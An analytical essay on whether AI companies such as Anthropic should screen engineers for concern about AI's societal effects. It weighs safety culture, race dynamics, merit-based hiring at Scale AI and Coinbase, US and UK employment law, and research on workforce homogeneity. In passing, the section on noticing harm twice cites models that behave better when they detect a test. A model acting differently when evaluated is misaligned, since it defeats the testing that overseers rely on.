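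Karnofsky saw hiring as only part of the solution. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for refusing to deploy a profitable but dangerous AI system, so he recommended legal structures that let a company put the public first. He also wanted companies to tell employees in advance what dangerous situations might arise and how the company might respond, and to make generally non-binding commitments about when they would stop. An engineer who hears such a warning before she joins has less reason to feel cheated later, whatever her views on society. He advised screening investors as well as employees, but screening investors has become harder for Anthropic now that anyone can buy its shares.

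The weakest premise is that people who care will favour accepting the loss. Shaya Zarkesh disputes it from experience in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left in about August 2026. Zarkesh believes Anthropic does select for altruistic employees and leaders. But people who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh found that this made compromises on safety easier to justify. The bar for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind seemed disturbingly high to Zarkesh. By this account, the company went over the years from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all to thinking it desirable to push the frontier forward.

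Zarkesh's point shows that the word "loss" is ambiguous. An employee might be willing to lose her own money and still fight a decision to stop, because she believes a less careful company would take Anthropic's place. Karnofsky's screening is meant to keep out people who would object because of their shares, but it could still let in plenty who would object out of concern for the world. Amodei acknowledges a related tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading the field gives the company more influence over its rivals but also speeds the field up.

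Anthropic has made some smaller sacrifices, or at least decisions that looked like sacrifices at the time. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended the company's record by pointing out that it had held back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, for four months. Anthropic also lost government contracts by refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. Mills points out that it is unclear whether either decision cost the company revenue overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app reached the top of the US app store charts. Neither episode comes close to testing how employees would behave if the company gave up its main product for good.

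### Noticing harm and reporting it

A company can't stop a problem that nobody has noticed. An engineer who has read that models may behave better when they detect a test will be suspicious of a model that does unusually well on exam-like questions, while a colleague who hasn't may just be pleased with the score. Similarly, one infrastructure engineer might see thousands of nearly identical requests for friendly letters to pensioners as a server load problem, while another might see them as a sign of fraud.

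Supporters see this as a reason to want interested people throughout the technical staff, not only on safety teams. They assume that engineers and researchers are often the first to encounter warning signs, and that recognising a sign takes some knowledge of what can go wrong. They also assume that people who care about AI's effects are more likely to have that knowledge, and that those who notice a problem will promptly report it to someone who can act.

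The IAEA's expert panel wanted nuclear workers to have a questioning attitude, which gives some indirect support to requiring an interest in AI's effects on society of every technical hire. But part of the trouble at Chernobyl was ignorance of the reactor's dangers, which an employer can correct after hiring people. If knowledge is enough, a company could give every new engineer a week's course on how AI systems cause harm, and reject nobody for lacking that interest. Supporters would have to reply that a course doesn't make people curious, and that people who are already curious will keep learning about dangers nobody had thought of when the course was written.

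The larger gap is between noticing a problem and reporting it. An engineer who reports one may have to delay a launch or embarrass a friend, and she may turn out to be wrong. Knowing a lot about AI's effects won't necessarily make her braver. Some people do speak out even when they lose a lot by it. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic and then, as Mills reported in September 2026, publicly warned that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. But the link between interest in society and willingness to report problems is the weakest part of this argument.

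Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer with no interest in AI's effects notices 30 per cent of warning signs, an interested one notices 50 per cent, and both report 60 per cent of what they notice. The interested engineer then reports 30 per cent of all warning signs and the other reports 18 per cent. In a team of five who each have an independent chance to catch the same sign, the probability that at least one reports it is 83 per cent if all five are interested and 63 per cent if none are.

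Now suppose the company doesn't change its hiring but makes reporting easier and safer, so that people report nine in ten of the signs they notice. The uninterested team's figure rises from 63 to 79 per cent, closing most of the gap with the interested team. Whether to screen for interest or improve reporting would then depend largely on which was cheaper, and a company could do both.

By the same arithmetic, having one interested engineer on an otherwise uninterested team of five raises the chance of catching a sign only from 63 to 68 per cent, so a company cannot get most of the benefit by putting one on each team. But ten uninterested engineers would catch 86 per cent of the signs that all of them had a chance to see. The benefit of numbers would probably be smaller in real teams, because colleagues read the same reports and tend to miss the same things. The case for requiring interest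 of everyone is therefore strongest where only one person is likely to see the evidence, as with the two odd test results.

Outsiders can judge only the combined effect of whom a company hires and how it manages them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, credits the company with having "hired and worked to establish" a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers it inadequate. He has little reason to flatter the company, but he doesn't separate the hiring from the work that followed.

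### Giving companies a reason to compete

The benefits so far all go to the company that does the screening, but Amodei (2026) hopes for an effect on the whole industry. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom in which commercial pressure makes every company less careful.

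Amodei's essay of 30 November explains how he thinks the race works. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed analyses of the risks help the public oversee AI companies. Responsible practices also attract talented people, so companies that want to hire them have to match those practices. For this reason, he asks new recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have named it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to coordinate it, and says people underestimate it for the same reason. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

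The chief executive runs the company that benefits, so he is not a neutral source, and his essay names neither the companies nor the practices. But an anonymous employee of an AI company has described much the same thing from the other side of the negotiation. In *Potential employees have a unique lever*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively), the employee explains how candidates can use a job offer to influence an employer.

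The method starts only after the company has made an offer, which it is unlikely to withdraw. The candidate says she is excited about the job but would find the decision easier if, for instance, the company had a larger alignment team or a more independent board. If she turns the offer down, she tells the recruiter why. The recruiter then has to explain to a manager how they lost her, and if enough candidates give the same reason, that reason reaches the people who set strategy. If she accepts, she publicly praises whatever safety practice attracted her, so that recruiters at other companies see that it helps attract candidates.

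The employee has seen candidates win concessions this way and has heard recruiters discuss the effect on strategy, but admits that this evidence is anecdotal. The post also gives an example from outside AI companies' hiring, in which Google changed its sexual harassment rules and let a Pentagon contract lapse after employees protested. A reader who works on US politics suggested in a comment that candidates for jobs unrelated to safety could have influence too, much as software engineers at *The New York Times* seem to have influenced its coverage. If so, it would matter whether ordinary programmers, and not only safety researchers, care about AI's effects.

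This works only if companies compete hard for skilled people, enough of those people care about safety, and they ask for similar things. Companies must also find it cheaper to improve than to recruit somebody else. The companies don't have to be sincere. Cold Takes argues that if a company takes precautions only to please recruits and the press, that still means enough people care about the risks to make precautions worthwhile.

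The forum post identifies a danger in the last of these conditions. Candidates have influence because the people who best understand where AI is heading also tend to worry about it, so a company that hires them for their understanding also hires people who are worried. The employee doubts this will always be true. If companies could find equally good engineers who made no demands, they might prefer them. An impact criterion offers some protection, since a company that requires everyone it hires to be concerned about AI's effects cannot easily switch to people who aren't. It also gives ambitious engineers a reason to learn about those effects.

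Yet candidates could put pressure on companies that never ask about values, so the race to the top does not strictly depend on an impact criterion. A strict requirement at one company might even weaken that race. If Anthropic hired most of the engineers who care about safety and its rivals learned to do without them, the rivals would have little reason to listen to them. The argument is strongest when every company wants to hire people who care about safety, including companies that would prefer they didn't care.

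The argument's most doubtful premise is that candidates give their real reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice on the whole but worries that candidates name a safety measure to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic, which would give the company they rejected a false idea of what matters in recruiting. Amodei makes his request after a candidate has accepted, when there is less need to impress anyone. Still, the request comes from the new employee's chief executive, and it is more comfortable to say you joined for the safety policy than for the shares.

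A false reason could still do some good for a while. A rival might set up a safety team because five candidates had praised Anthropic's, even if the praise was insincere. But if the rival kept losing recruits to Anthropic at the same rate, its managers might conclude that the team had been a waste of money.

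## The case for hiring on skill and conduct alone

An AI company could ignore engineers' views on AI's effects on society and still judge their conduct as well as their skill. It could reject a brilliant programmer who had hidden a fault from a customer, and ask referees whether an applicant admits mistakes. People who favour hiring this way may accept that AI can do serious harm, but they object to making an engineer's views on that harm a condition of the job. They think this condition is a poor way to make AI safe, distracts from merit, and is unfair.

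### Leaving safety to the system

A bank counts its money at the end of the day, requires two people to open the vault and sends in auditors, so it doesn't have to rely on how much its cashiers care about honesty. Opponents of the impact criterion think an AI company should protect the public similarly. Specialists would work out how a model could do harm, other people would test for those harms, reviewers would check important changes to the code, and somebody outside the product team would have the authority to stop a release. A company that is safe only when every one of its several thousand engineers is conscientious is badly designed, because even people who care deeply about society get tired and miss things.

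Independent testing can greatly reduce the benefit of hiring engineers for their interest in AI's effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers without this interest catch 30 of every 100 serious faults in their own work, and engineers with it catch 50. With no other checks, hiring only interested engineers keeps 20 more faults from reaching the public. If an independent test then catches nine in ten of the remaining faults, 7 get through from the uninterested engineers' work and 5 from the interested engineers' work, a difference of 2. A second test, just as good and independent of the first, cuts the difference to 0.2.

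On this view, a company could still require concern about AI's effects from the specialists who choose which dangers to test for and from anyone who can stop a release, but it would have no reason to require it of an engineer who keeps the servers running.

Supporters reply that the same engineers write the tests, decide what counts as a pass and maintain the records that reviewers read. If uninterested engineers also write a worse test, which finds only six in ten of the remaining faults, their company lets 28 faults through while the other still lets 5 through. That gap of 23 is larger than the gap of 20 there would be with no test. Checks make engineers' attitudes matter less only if those attitudes don't affect the quality of the checks. Opponents would say that the quality depends on skill and on whether managers give people time to do the job properly. The evidence on that comes mostly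 from hospitals, factories and other industries.

No set of checks covers every decision. The State of AI, a website, points out that individual researchers still decide whether to publish a result or report a problem, and calls the difference between a believer and someone waiting for the share sale "a real operational risk". It quotes Josh Millet, the head of Criteria, as saying that agreement on values predicts who will speak up when doing so hurts their own interests. Criteria sells hiring assessments, so Millet benefits if employers think values are worth measuring.

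The argument from division of labour is strongest when the people who check the work are independent of the people who do it. It applies well to an infrastructure engineer whose every change goes through a separate reviewer, but poorly to a small company where the same five people train the model, write its safety tests and decide whether it has passed.

### Merit at Scale AI and Coinbase

According to the merit argument, an employer that selects for anything besides ability hires less able people. This matters for safety too, because a weak engineer writes weak tests, however much she worries about the future. How much ability a company loses depends on how many strong candidates fail the extra requirement or don't apply because of it. Two technology companies have taken public positions that only superficially resemble hiring on merit alone.

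Scale AI supplies data to companies that train AI models. In 2024 its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, announced that the company would hire on "merit, excellence, and intelligence", or MEI, a play on DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). In the company's *Meritocracy at Scale*, he promised to hire only the best person for each job and said the company unapologetically preferred very smart people. Scale had almost a thousand employees by then, and Wang still interviewed every recruit or approved their file. He wrote that "orthodoxy or virtue signaling" had never swayed these decisions.

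*Elon Musk and other DEI critics are latching on to 'MEI'* (McGlauflin, 2024) reports that Musk and others praised the phrase, while experts on the subject thought it missed the point. A year later Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Wang. Nusca (2025) called the deal the world's most expensive "acqui-hire", a purchase made to acquire staff. Meta evidently thought highly of Wang, but the price is weak evidence about the policy. Wang presented MEI as a written version of what Scale already did, so there is no clear before and after to compare.

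Wang rules out selecting candidates by race and gender, but he does not mention their views on AI. He says people should be judged on their character as well as their talent and work ethic, and he describes a job offer as an invitation to "join our mission".

He had earlier been much blunter about the mission. In *Hire people who give a shit*, a staff memo he later published as alexw, he said he mainly screened for whether candidates cared about Scale and about their work in general. He wrote it before Scale grew from about 75 people to 150. He thought the company had no future if it hired people who did not identify with its mission, and he feared it would become "a credential rather than a cult". Because candidates can fake enthusiasm, he asked them about the hardest they had ever worked on something, how many hours a week it took, why they cared, and whether it had been worth it. This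 is a demanding test of mission alignment and devotion to work, but a candidate could pass it without ever having thought about AI's effects on society.

In September 2020, after employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase walked out over its stance on the Black Lives Matter movement, chief executive Brian Armstrong told staff to keep politics out of work and offered severance to anyone who disagreed. *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy* (Roberts, 2020) reports that about 60 people accepted the package, worth four to six months' pay. Armstrong said that people from under-represented groups had not left in disproportionate numbers. But the departures included John Russ, the company's highest-ranking Black executive, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Politics and the Workplace*.

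The same case study describes Basecamp, a software company that lost more than a third of its staff after introducing a comparable policy in 2021. The leaders of Basecamp and Coinbase later said the change had made their organisations stronger, but they were judging their own decisions. Coinbase lost only 5 per cent of its staff under similar rules, so an AI company's losses would be hard to predict from these two cases. Google moved in the same direction in April 2024. It fired 28 employees after a group occupied a senior executive's office to protest against its cloud contract with Israel, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then told staff that the company was "mission first". Roberts (2024), in *Google CEO’s new memo on employee activism echoes progressive villain Coinbase*, noted that his language closely resembled Armstrong's.

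Armstrong's rule is narrower than it first appears. In extracts from his memo, reproduced in the online notes of a reader who goes by pelayoarbues, he bars debate about causes and candidates "unrelated to work" but says that he wants employees to feel safe disagreeing about the work itself. An engineer at Coinbase could not use a staff meeting to campaign on policing, but she could presumably ask whether a new product would tempt people to gamble away their savings. At an AI company, the effects of AI on the people who use it are just as much a part of the work. The rule would therefore stop an interviewer from asking about immigration or tax, but it would allow the company to consider a candidate's interest in AI's effects on society.

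The boundary can still be hard to draw. Armstrong wrote the memo partly because some employees had taken Coinbase's mission of economic freedom to include every form of equality and justice, when he meant something much narrower. Interviewers could stretch "societal impacts" in the same way. One might start by asking how chatbots affect lonely teenagers and end up asking what the candidate thinks of capitalism.

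Coinbase also asks engineers to believe in its mission. In *Staff Security Engineer, InfraSec*, a job advertisement from February 2026, the company says it wants someone who "believes in the power of crypto" to update the financial system. It lists a commitment to advancing an open financial system as a requirement, alongside seven years' experience in infrastructure security. Armstrong had always been open about this. When Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, criticised the 2020 memo, Armstrong replied, "We are political about one thing: our mission", according to Emily Parker, an editor at the news site CoinDesk. In 2022, after a petition called for the removal of three Coinbase executives, he told unhappy employees to quit and find a company they believed in, according to Fortune (2022).

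The two companies' records can't show how an employer would do if it hired engineers on skill and conduct alone, because both companies rejected one kind of social concern but kept a test of loyalty to the mission. An engineer who had studied cryptocurrency and concluded that it harms ordinary savers would show the kind of interest that an impact criterion is meant to find, but would be a poor match for Coinbase's advertisement.

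Supporters of the criterion answer the merit argument by saying that caring about harm is part of merit if it makes an engineer better at the job. But an employer can use the same reasoning to defend almost any preference, including a fondness for crypto, so opponents can fairly ask a company to show that a trait improves the work before it rejects anyone for lacking it.

### Belief and conduct

Even if a company did show that, opponents might still think the requirement unfair, because an employer has a stronger claim to judge what people do at work than what they believe. An engineer can follow a rule she disagrees with, but if an employer asks her to change her beliefs, she can only pretend to. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so if all of them rejected people with a particular opinion, those people would lose access to a whole line of work. Conduct is also easier to check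 than belief, because former colleagues have seen it.

An employer that hires only on skill and conduct can ask a candidate about a time she found a problem just before a deadline, but not how likely she thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe, since that is a question about belief. It can also ask what might go wrong with the system she would be building and how she would test for it. That is a question about knowledge, and someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated can answer it as well as anyone else.

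Anthropic's culture interview mixes questions about conduct with questions about attitudes. The moral quandary that Mills describes is a question about conduct, although the follow-up questions about feelings go beyond that. The question about the stock falling to zero is about the candidate's attitude to a hypothetical event. The Decoder reports that candidates also face questions about their worldview.

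Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* describes an anonymous post by a rejected candidate who said a conversation with an Anthropic recruiter had felt more like a test of viewpoints than of skills. The candidate had given an answer that looked beyond any one company, and thought the recruiter took it badly. The feedback reportedly asked them to "reflect" and consider getting back in touch later. That advice fits the candidate's suspicion better than it fits a weak coding test, but an interviewer who had found them dismissive or unprepared might also have given it. We can't tell which happened from one disappointed applicant's account.

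Supporters of hiring for interest in AI's effects can point out that many employers care what their staff believe. Few people would criticise a refugee charity for preferring an accountant who wanted to help refugees. The comparison is weaker for a company that pays its engineers in shares and has customers in every industry, but an AI company with a public mission has at least some of the charity's reasons.

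They can also argue that questions about conduct are less neutral than they look. A new graduate may never have faced a serious dilemma at work. An engineer who once gave a document to a journalist will seem brave to one interviewer and disloyal to another, so the interviewer's own values still affect the judgment. Wang's question about weekly hours concerns only past conduct, yet a father of two small children may give a less impressive answer than an equally dedicated colleague who lives alone.

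The fairness argument is strongest against rejecting people for their predictions about AI. Two engineers can disagree completely about whether AI might escape human control and still both care how it affects people. One spends her evenings reading about runaway systems. The other thinks that risk is science fiction, but he volunteers for a group that helps people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm. Both fit the wording in Anthropic's job advertisements about caring for the societal impacts of one's work. An interviewer who rejects the second engineer for his forecast is applying a stricter requirement than the one the company advertised.

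### What the law protects

American employers may generally reject an applicant for any reason the law does not forbid. The main federal statute on the subject, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Religion here includes moral beliefs held as strongly as a traditional religious faith, but political and social philosophies normally don't count. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect applicants from private companies either, because it restrains only the government, as the law firm Shouse Law Group explains.

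California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, goes further on politics. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1101*, forbids employers to adopt any rule that dictates, or tends to dictate, their employees' politics. Section 1102 forbids them to push employees into or out of political activity by threatening to fire them. Breaking either section is a crime for which a company can be fined up to $5,000, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and employees can also sue.

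The California Attorney General has called the meaning of political activity the most difficult question in interpreting these sections. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court held that the term goes beyond elections and parties to include espousing a cause and taking "some degree of action" to win other people over. Campaigning for gay rights therefore qualified. Merely holding an opinion does not clearly qualify, and SHRM, an association for human resources managers, found no specific protection for political speech or beliefs in California's main anti-discrimination act.

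Both sections refer to employees, which leaves some doubt about whether they protect job applicants. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, interprets a footnote in the 1979 judgment as protecting applicants too. Plaintiff Magazine's *Let's talk politics* says only that the court noted the sections might apply to applicants, but it also cites a 1991 appeal ruling that treated the question as decided in their favour. Kelley and Torres (2024), writing for a law firm that represents employers, say that the employer must also have had a political motive, and that some courts require the claimant to identify a rule, regulation or policy.

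British law protects beliefs more widely. In the leading case, Grainger, a large property company, made Tim Nicholson redundant, and he said it had chosen him because of his belief in climate change, which affected where he lived and how he travelled. According to Casemine's *Grainger Plc & Ors v. Nicholson*, the appeal concerned the preliminary question of whether the law could protect such a belief. In November 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that it could.

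The tribunal set five tests, which courts now apply under the Equality Act 2010. The person must genuinely hold the belief. The belief must be more than an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour. It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and consistent with other people's fundamental rights. Nicholson's case shows how a belief can pass the second test. Thompsons' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson* quotes the first judge, who found that Nicholson had settled views and acted on them "in the way in which he leads his life". The judge contrasted these views with a mere opinion on whether air travel is good for the environment.

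Applicants in the US and Britain can challenge a requirement that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs people could do well without one, because the requirement excluded far more Black workers than white ones. To defend such a requirement, American employers must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, while British employers must show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

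If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women passed a culture interview, the women's pass rate would be 70 per cent of the men's, below the four-fifths that American regulators have traditionally treated as a warning sign. None of the published accounts of Anthropic's interview gives pass rates by sex, race or nationality, so there is no evidence that it has this effect. But candidates from countries where people seldom discuss their feelings with strangers could do badly in an interview that several applicants compared to therapy.

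### A rejected sceptic

Suppose an infrastructure engineer applies for the same job in an AI company's San Francisco and London offices. He passes every technical round. In the culture interview he says that he thinks people overstate the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that he worries more about fraud. Both offices reject him, and the interviewer's notes give his opinion as the reason. The notes make his case unusually easy to prove, since most candidates never see such notes and a company can usually point to something else it disliked.

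He has no federal claim in the United States, because scepticism about a technological forecast is not a religion. He could have one if his scepticism came from his faith, such as a belief that God would not let humanity destroy itself.

In California his claim is weak if he only answered a question. It would be much stronger if he had spent his weekends campaigning against a bill to regulate AI and the notes showed that this counted against him, because he would then have espoused a cause and acted on it. His claim would also be stronger against a company with a fixed policy of rejecting people like him than against one interviewer who disliked his politics, because some courts look for a rule or policy. A company that made its preference a formal requirement might treat candidates more consistently but run a greater legal risk in this respect.

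In London, his main difficulty is the second of the five tests. If he says that the evidence so far hasn't convinced him, that sounds close to an opinion based on the present state of information. He would have a better chance if his scepticism were part of a wider conviction that he had arranged his life around, such as a duty to develop technology for the sake of the poor. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) points out that the ruling did not entirely resolve how the law should treat beliefs that depend on scientific evidence. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe is about how to read uncertain evidence, so it raises the same unresolved question. No court in either country appears to have decided whether a belief about AI risk qualifies for protection.

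In London, the engineer has another argument, because the Equality Act also protects people who lack a belief. If concern about AI catastrophe is a philosophical belief, as Nicholson's concern about the climate was, then the company has rejected him for not sharing it. The more the company describes that concern as a deep conviction that guides its employees' lives, the stronger his claim becomes. The Act lets employers require a belief in limited circumstances, but the company would have to persuade a tribunal that an engineer must share this concern to maintain servers properly.

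## The case that it selects for agreement with the company

Some opponents of the impact criterion agree that AI engineers should care about society, but doubt that an AI company can find such engineers by interviewing them. The interviewer works for the company and has usually accepted its view of AI. To that interviewer, a candidate who shares the view will sound thoughtful, while one who has studied the same evidence and concluded that the company is part of the problem may sound confused or hostile. A company that hires this way could end up with thousands of employees who care about AI's effects but rarely suspect that the company is making those effects worse.

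### How workforces grow alike

In 1987 the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations fill up with similar people in three steps. People apply where they expect to find others like themselves (attraction), employers choose applicants who resemble the existing staff (selection), and recruits leave if they don't fit (attrition). Billsberry (2004) explains in *ASA Theory* that Schneider and his colleagues expected this to harm organisations by making them ingrown and resistant to change.

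Moderate differences in who applies, who is hired and who stays can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 engineers would consider working for an AI company and half of them believe the company makes AI safer. If 300 believers and 200 doubters apply, believers make up 60 per cent of applicants. If the company hires 30 of those believers and 12 of the doubters, believers make up 71 per cent of recruits. If 27 of the believers and 8 of the doubters are still there two years later, believers make up 77 per cent of those who remain.

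The evidence for Schneider's model comes from other industries and is mixed. The largest study that Billsberry reviews compared the personality tests of 12,739 managers from 142 organisations and found that each organisation's managers had a distinctive profile. In another study, of 93 top management teams at American banks and financial companies, executives who differed more from their teammates in traits such as age and education were more likely to leave. But when Billsberry compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' staff, he found that the applicants had chosen a type of work, with no sign that they had applied to companies that shared their values. *Do People Make the Place?*, an earlier test on people with job offers from two organisations, also found only weak support for the attraction step.

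Attraction is probably stronger at Anthropic than at a water company, because Anthropic's chief executive publishes long essays about his beliefs. But selection matters most to the critics' argument. Billsberry thought that selection and attrition might well have more influence than attraction, because both usually involve meeting the people who already work there.

Whether a uniform workforce does harm is a separate question. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) reports that mixed workforces have more conflict and higher turnover, but that studies also link them to more innovation and better strategic decisions. Most of this research is about differences such as age, sex and education. It supports the critics only if differences of opinion about AI have similar effects.

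### Interviewers who hire themselves

For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed 120 people who helped to hire graduates for elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, 40 from each industry. She asked those who screened applications to judge invented résumés. She also spent nine months as an unpaid intern in one firm's recruiting department, where she could not sit in on job interviews but questioned the interviewers afterwards and attended the meetings at which they chose whom to hire. Rivera had planned to study gender, but changed the subject when she noticed how often people judged candidates by their similarity to themselves or their colleagues.

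Three quarters of the lawyers, 65 per cent of the bankers and 40 per cent of the consultants said "fit" was their most important criterion in interviews. They mostly meant hobbies, background and manner. About four-fifths of the interviewers used some version of a test in which they imagined being stuck at an airport with the candidate. One banker saw squash on a résumé, said he loved anyone who played it, and ranked the applicant first.

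Rivera found that the firms also wanted candidates to show interest in the firm, and that interviewers often scored this by whether a candidate's reasons for choosing it matched their own. A consultant praised one applicant because she "went through the same thought process that I went through". Anthropic's recruiters, who want to hear why a candidate prefers Anthropic to its rivals, could just as easily mistake agreement with their own reasons for interest in the company.

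Fit mattered least in consulting, where interviewers also gave candidates a business problem to solve, and most in law, where interviews were informal conversations. Anthropic's culture interview, which has suggested questions but no full script, is more like the law firms' interviews.

Rivera's study is good evidence that interviewers reward similarity without meaning any harm, but she studied shared tastes more than shared beliefs. She relied heavily on what interviewers told her, and did not follow the recruits to see who did the job well. Similarity can also help an outsider. A soft-spoken banker who felt untypical of his firm fought for a shy applicant when many of his colleagues were looking for a "frat boy". The applicant got the job. An AI company that let some of its own sceptics conduct culture interviews might hire a more varied workforce.

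### Good employees in a harmful company

The AI researcher Vojta Kovařík (2025) argues in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that a company could do a great deal of harm even if its interviews worked perfectly and everyone it hired would hate to see AI do harm.

Kovařík imagines a company with two options. The first has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. With the second, the company is certain to lose 20 per cent of its market share. Bankruptcy and the end of the world both leave shareholders with nothing, so in purely financial terms they are equally bad. If the company is worth 100 and its value follows its market share, the gamble has an expected value of 90 and the careful option 80. A company that followed its financial interests would gamble. He asks how it could do so when every employee would prefer to lose the market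 share.

Selective hiring is one way a company could end up with staff who agree with it. Suppose 100 equally able engineers estimate the danger, and twenty each put it at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent. Their average, 10 per cent, is correct. If only the forty who put it below 8 per cent join the company, its staff will put the danger at 4 per cent on average, and may sincerely think the risk is worth taking. This can happen even if recruiters don't look for optimists, because pessimists may not apply and interviewers may find the ones who do gloomy. A company could also end up with people who are too shy to object. Amodei's preference for low egos would have this effect if interviewers mistook deference for modesty.

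An impact criterion could correct part of this bias by favouring people who take the danger seriously. It does less to counter Kovařík's other mechanisms, which take effect after people join.

Imagine that twelve engineers all think a launch is unsafe. Their managers could replace one or two of them within days, but not eight. Each engineer would refuse to work on the launch if seven others also refused, but they have no safe way to find this out about each other and act together. An engineer who refuses alone may lose her job to somebody who complies, so the launch goes ahead even though all twelve care. Kovařík points out that replacing even one person takes time and probably leaves the company with less skill, so he advises people to refuse anyway.

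Employees may also lack the information they need to object. One team might know that a model behaves better when it detects a test, another that customers have connected it to hospital equipment, and a third that the monitoring software misses some alerts. Each fact looks manageable by itself, and only someone who knew all three would be alarmed. A company could keep such teams apart deliberately, but busy teams in a large company often don't talk to one another anyway. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the post, thought selective hiring was very real but that keeping information separate probably explained little so far.

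A company can lose its dissenters without firing them. If managers give more computing power to teams whose work helps the next product, a team that studies inconvenient risks will fall behind, and its members may leave in frustration. This can happen even if the managers only back the most useful projects. Kovařík expects most habits like this to develop without a plan, because companies whose habits make them money tend to outlast their competitors.

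He uses the mechanisms to show that a company of decent people can still be harmful, and does not try to measure how much each one matters. For all he knows, the overall effect could favour responsible behaviour. His argument shows that hiring people who care is not enough. Most supporters of the criterion would accept that, since Karnofsky and the nuclear safety panel both wanted other protections as well. The argument would count against the criterion only if screening made some of these mechanisms worse.

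### When a mission justifies risk

Screening could select for agreement with the company by filling it with people who think a rival would be more dangerous, a belief that Zarkesh encountered at Anthropic. An employee who left Anthropic in 2026 gave *The Washington Post* a similar account, summarizing the company's attitude as "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

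The reasoning behind racing can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks that speeding up would raise her company's chance of building the most powerful AI before its rival by 20 percentage points, but would also add 3 points to the risk of catastrophe whoever wins. Speeding up makes sense to her if she thinks catastrophe is more than 15 points more likely if the rival wins, because a fifth of that difference is then more than the 3 points added by hurrying. If she thinks the difference is 10 points, speeding up removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so she should want to slow down. She should want to race if she thinks it is 20 points, since speeding up then removes 4.

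If the rival's engineers believe the same about her company, both companies race, neither gains on the other, and the risk rises by 6 points. Everyone involved cares about the outcome and has calculated correctly, but the staff of at least one company must be wrong about which is safer. A commenter on Kovařík's post found it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies think theirs would use power better than whichever company replaced it.

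Concern about AI doesn't protect people from this mistake and may encourage it. In a 2022 memo, which *The Washington Post* found in court records, Amodei put the chance that highly capable AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 per cent. Somebody who accepts that figure has a very strong altruistic reason to beat a careless rival, which somebody who thinks AI is harmless doesn't have. The more such a person trusts the company, the more likely she is to urge it on rather than slow it down. A culture interview that rewards both concern and trust will therefore tend to select people who would race.

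Supporters of the criterion can reply that one company may be safer than the others, in which case its engineers would be right to want it to win. Even then, the public would be better off if those engineers had reached that view by examining the company's record. An interviewer could ask them what would change their minds.

### Whether concerned engineers should join

Some critics tell people who worry about AI not to work at AI companies at all. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, applies this even to people who would work only on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Ellen argues that engineers make AI systems more complex faster than researchers can find ways to contain them, and that techniques for controlling models also help companies sell them. Managers can move safety researchers to other work under threat of dismissal.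 Employing safety researchers also helps a company look serious about safety, which attracts idealistic people to its capabilities teams. On this view, hiring researchers for their interest in AI's effects on society does harm when it succeeds, because it brings conscientious people into work they ought to refuse.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gave less definite advice in 2023. It called the question complicated and warned that some jobs at leading AI companies could be very harmful, while others might be among the best ways to reduce the danger. It had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe should consider work that advances AI capabilities, and the 11 who answered disagreed with each other. When Ellen published the case against joining, an 80,000 Hours staff member replied that even a job outside safety could be the best step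 for some readers. Ellen objected that many people would click through from the organisation's job board without reading its warnings.

According to 80,000 Hours, a good employee can become part of an organisation's conscience, and criticism carries more weight when it comes from somebody who does her job well. But it passed on a warning that people can absorb their colleagues' views without hearing an argument they would have accepted beforehand. It told readers to keep in touch with people outside the company who share their concerns, and to avoid positions they could not afford to leave. It thought that people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure should probably not work at an AI company.

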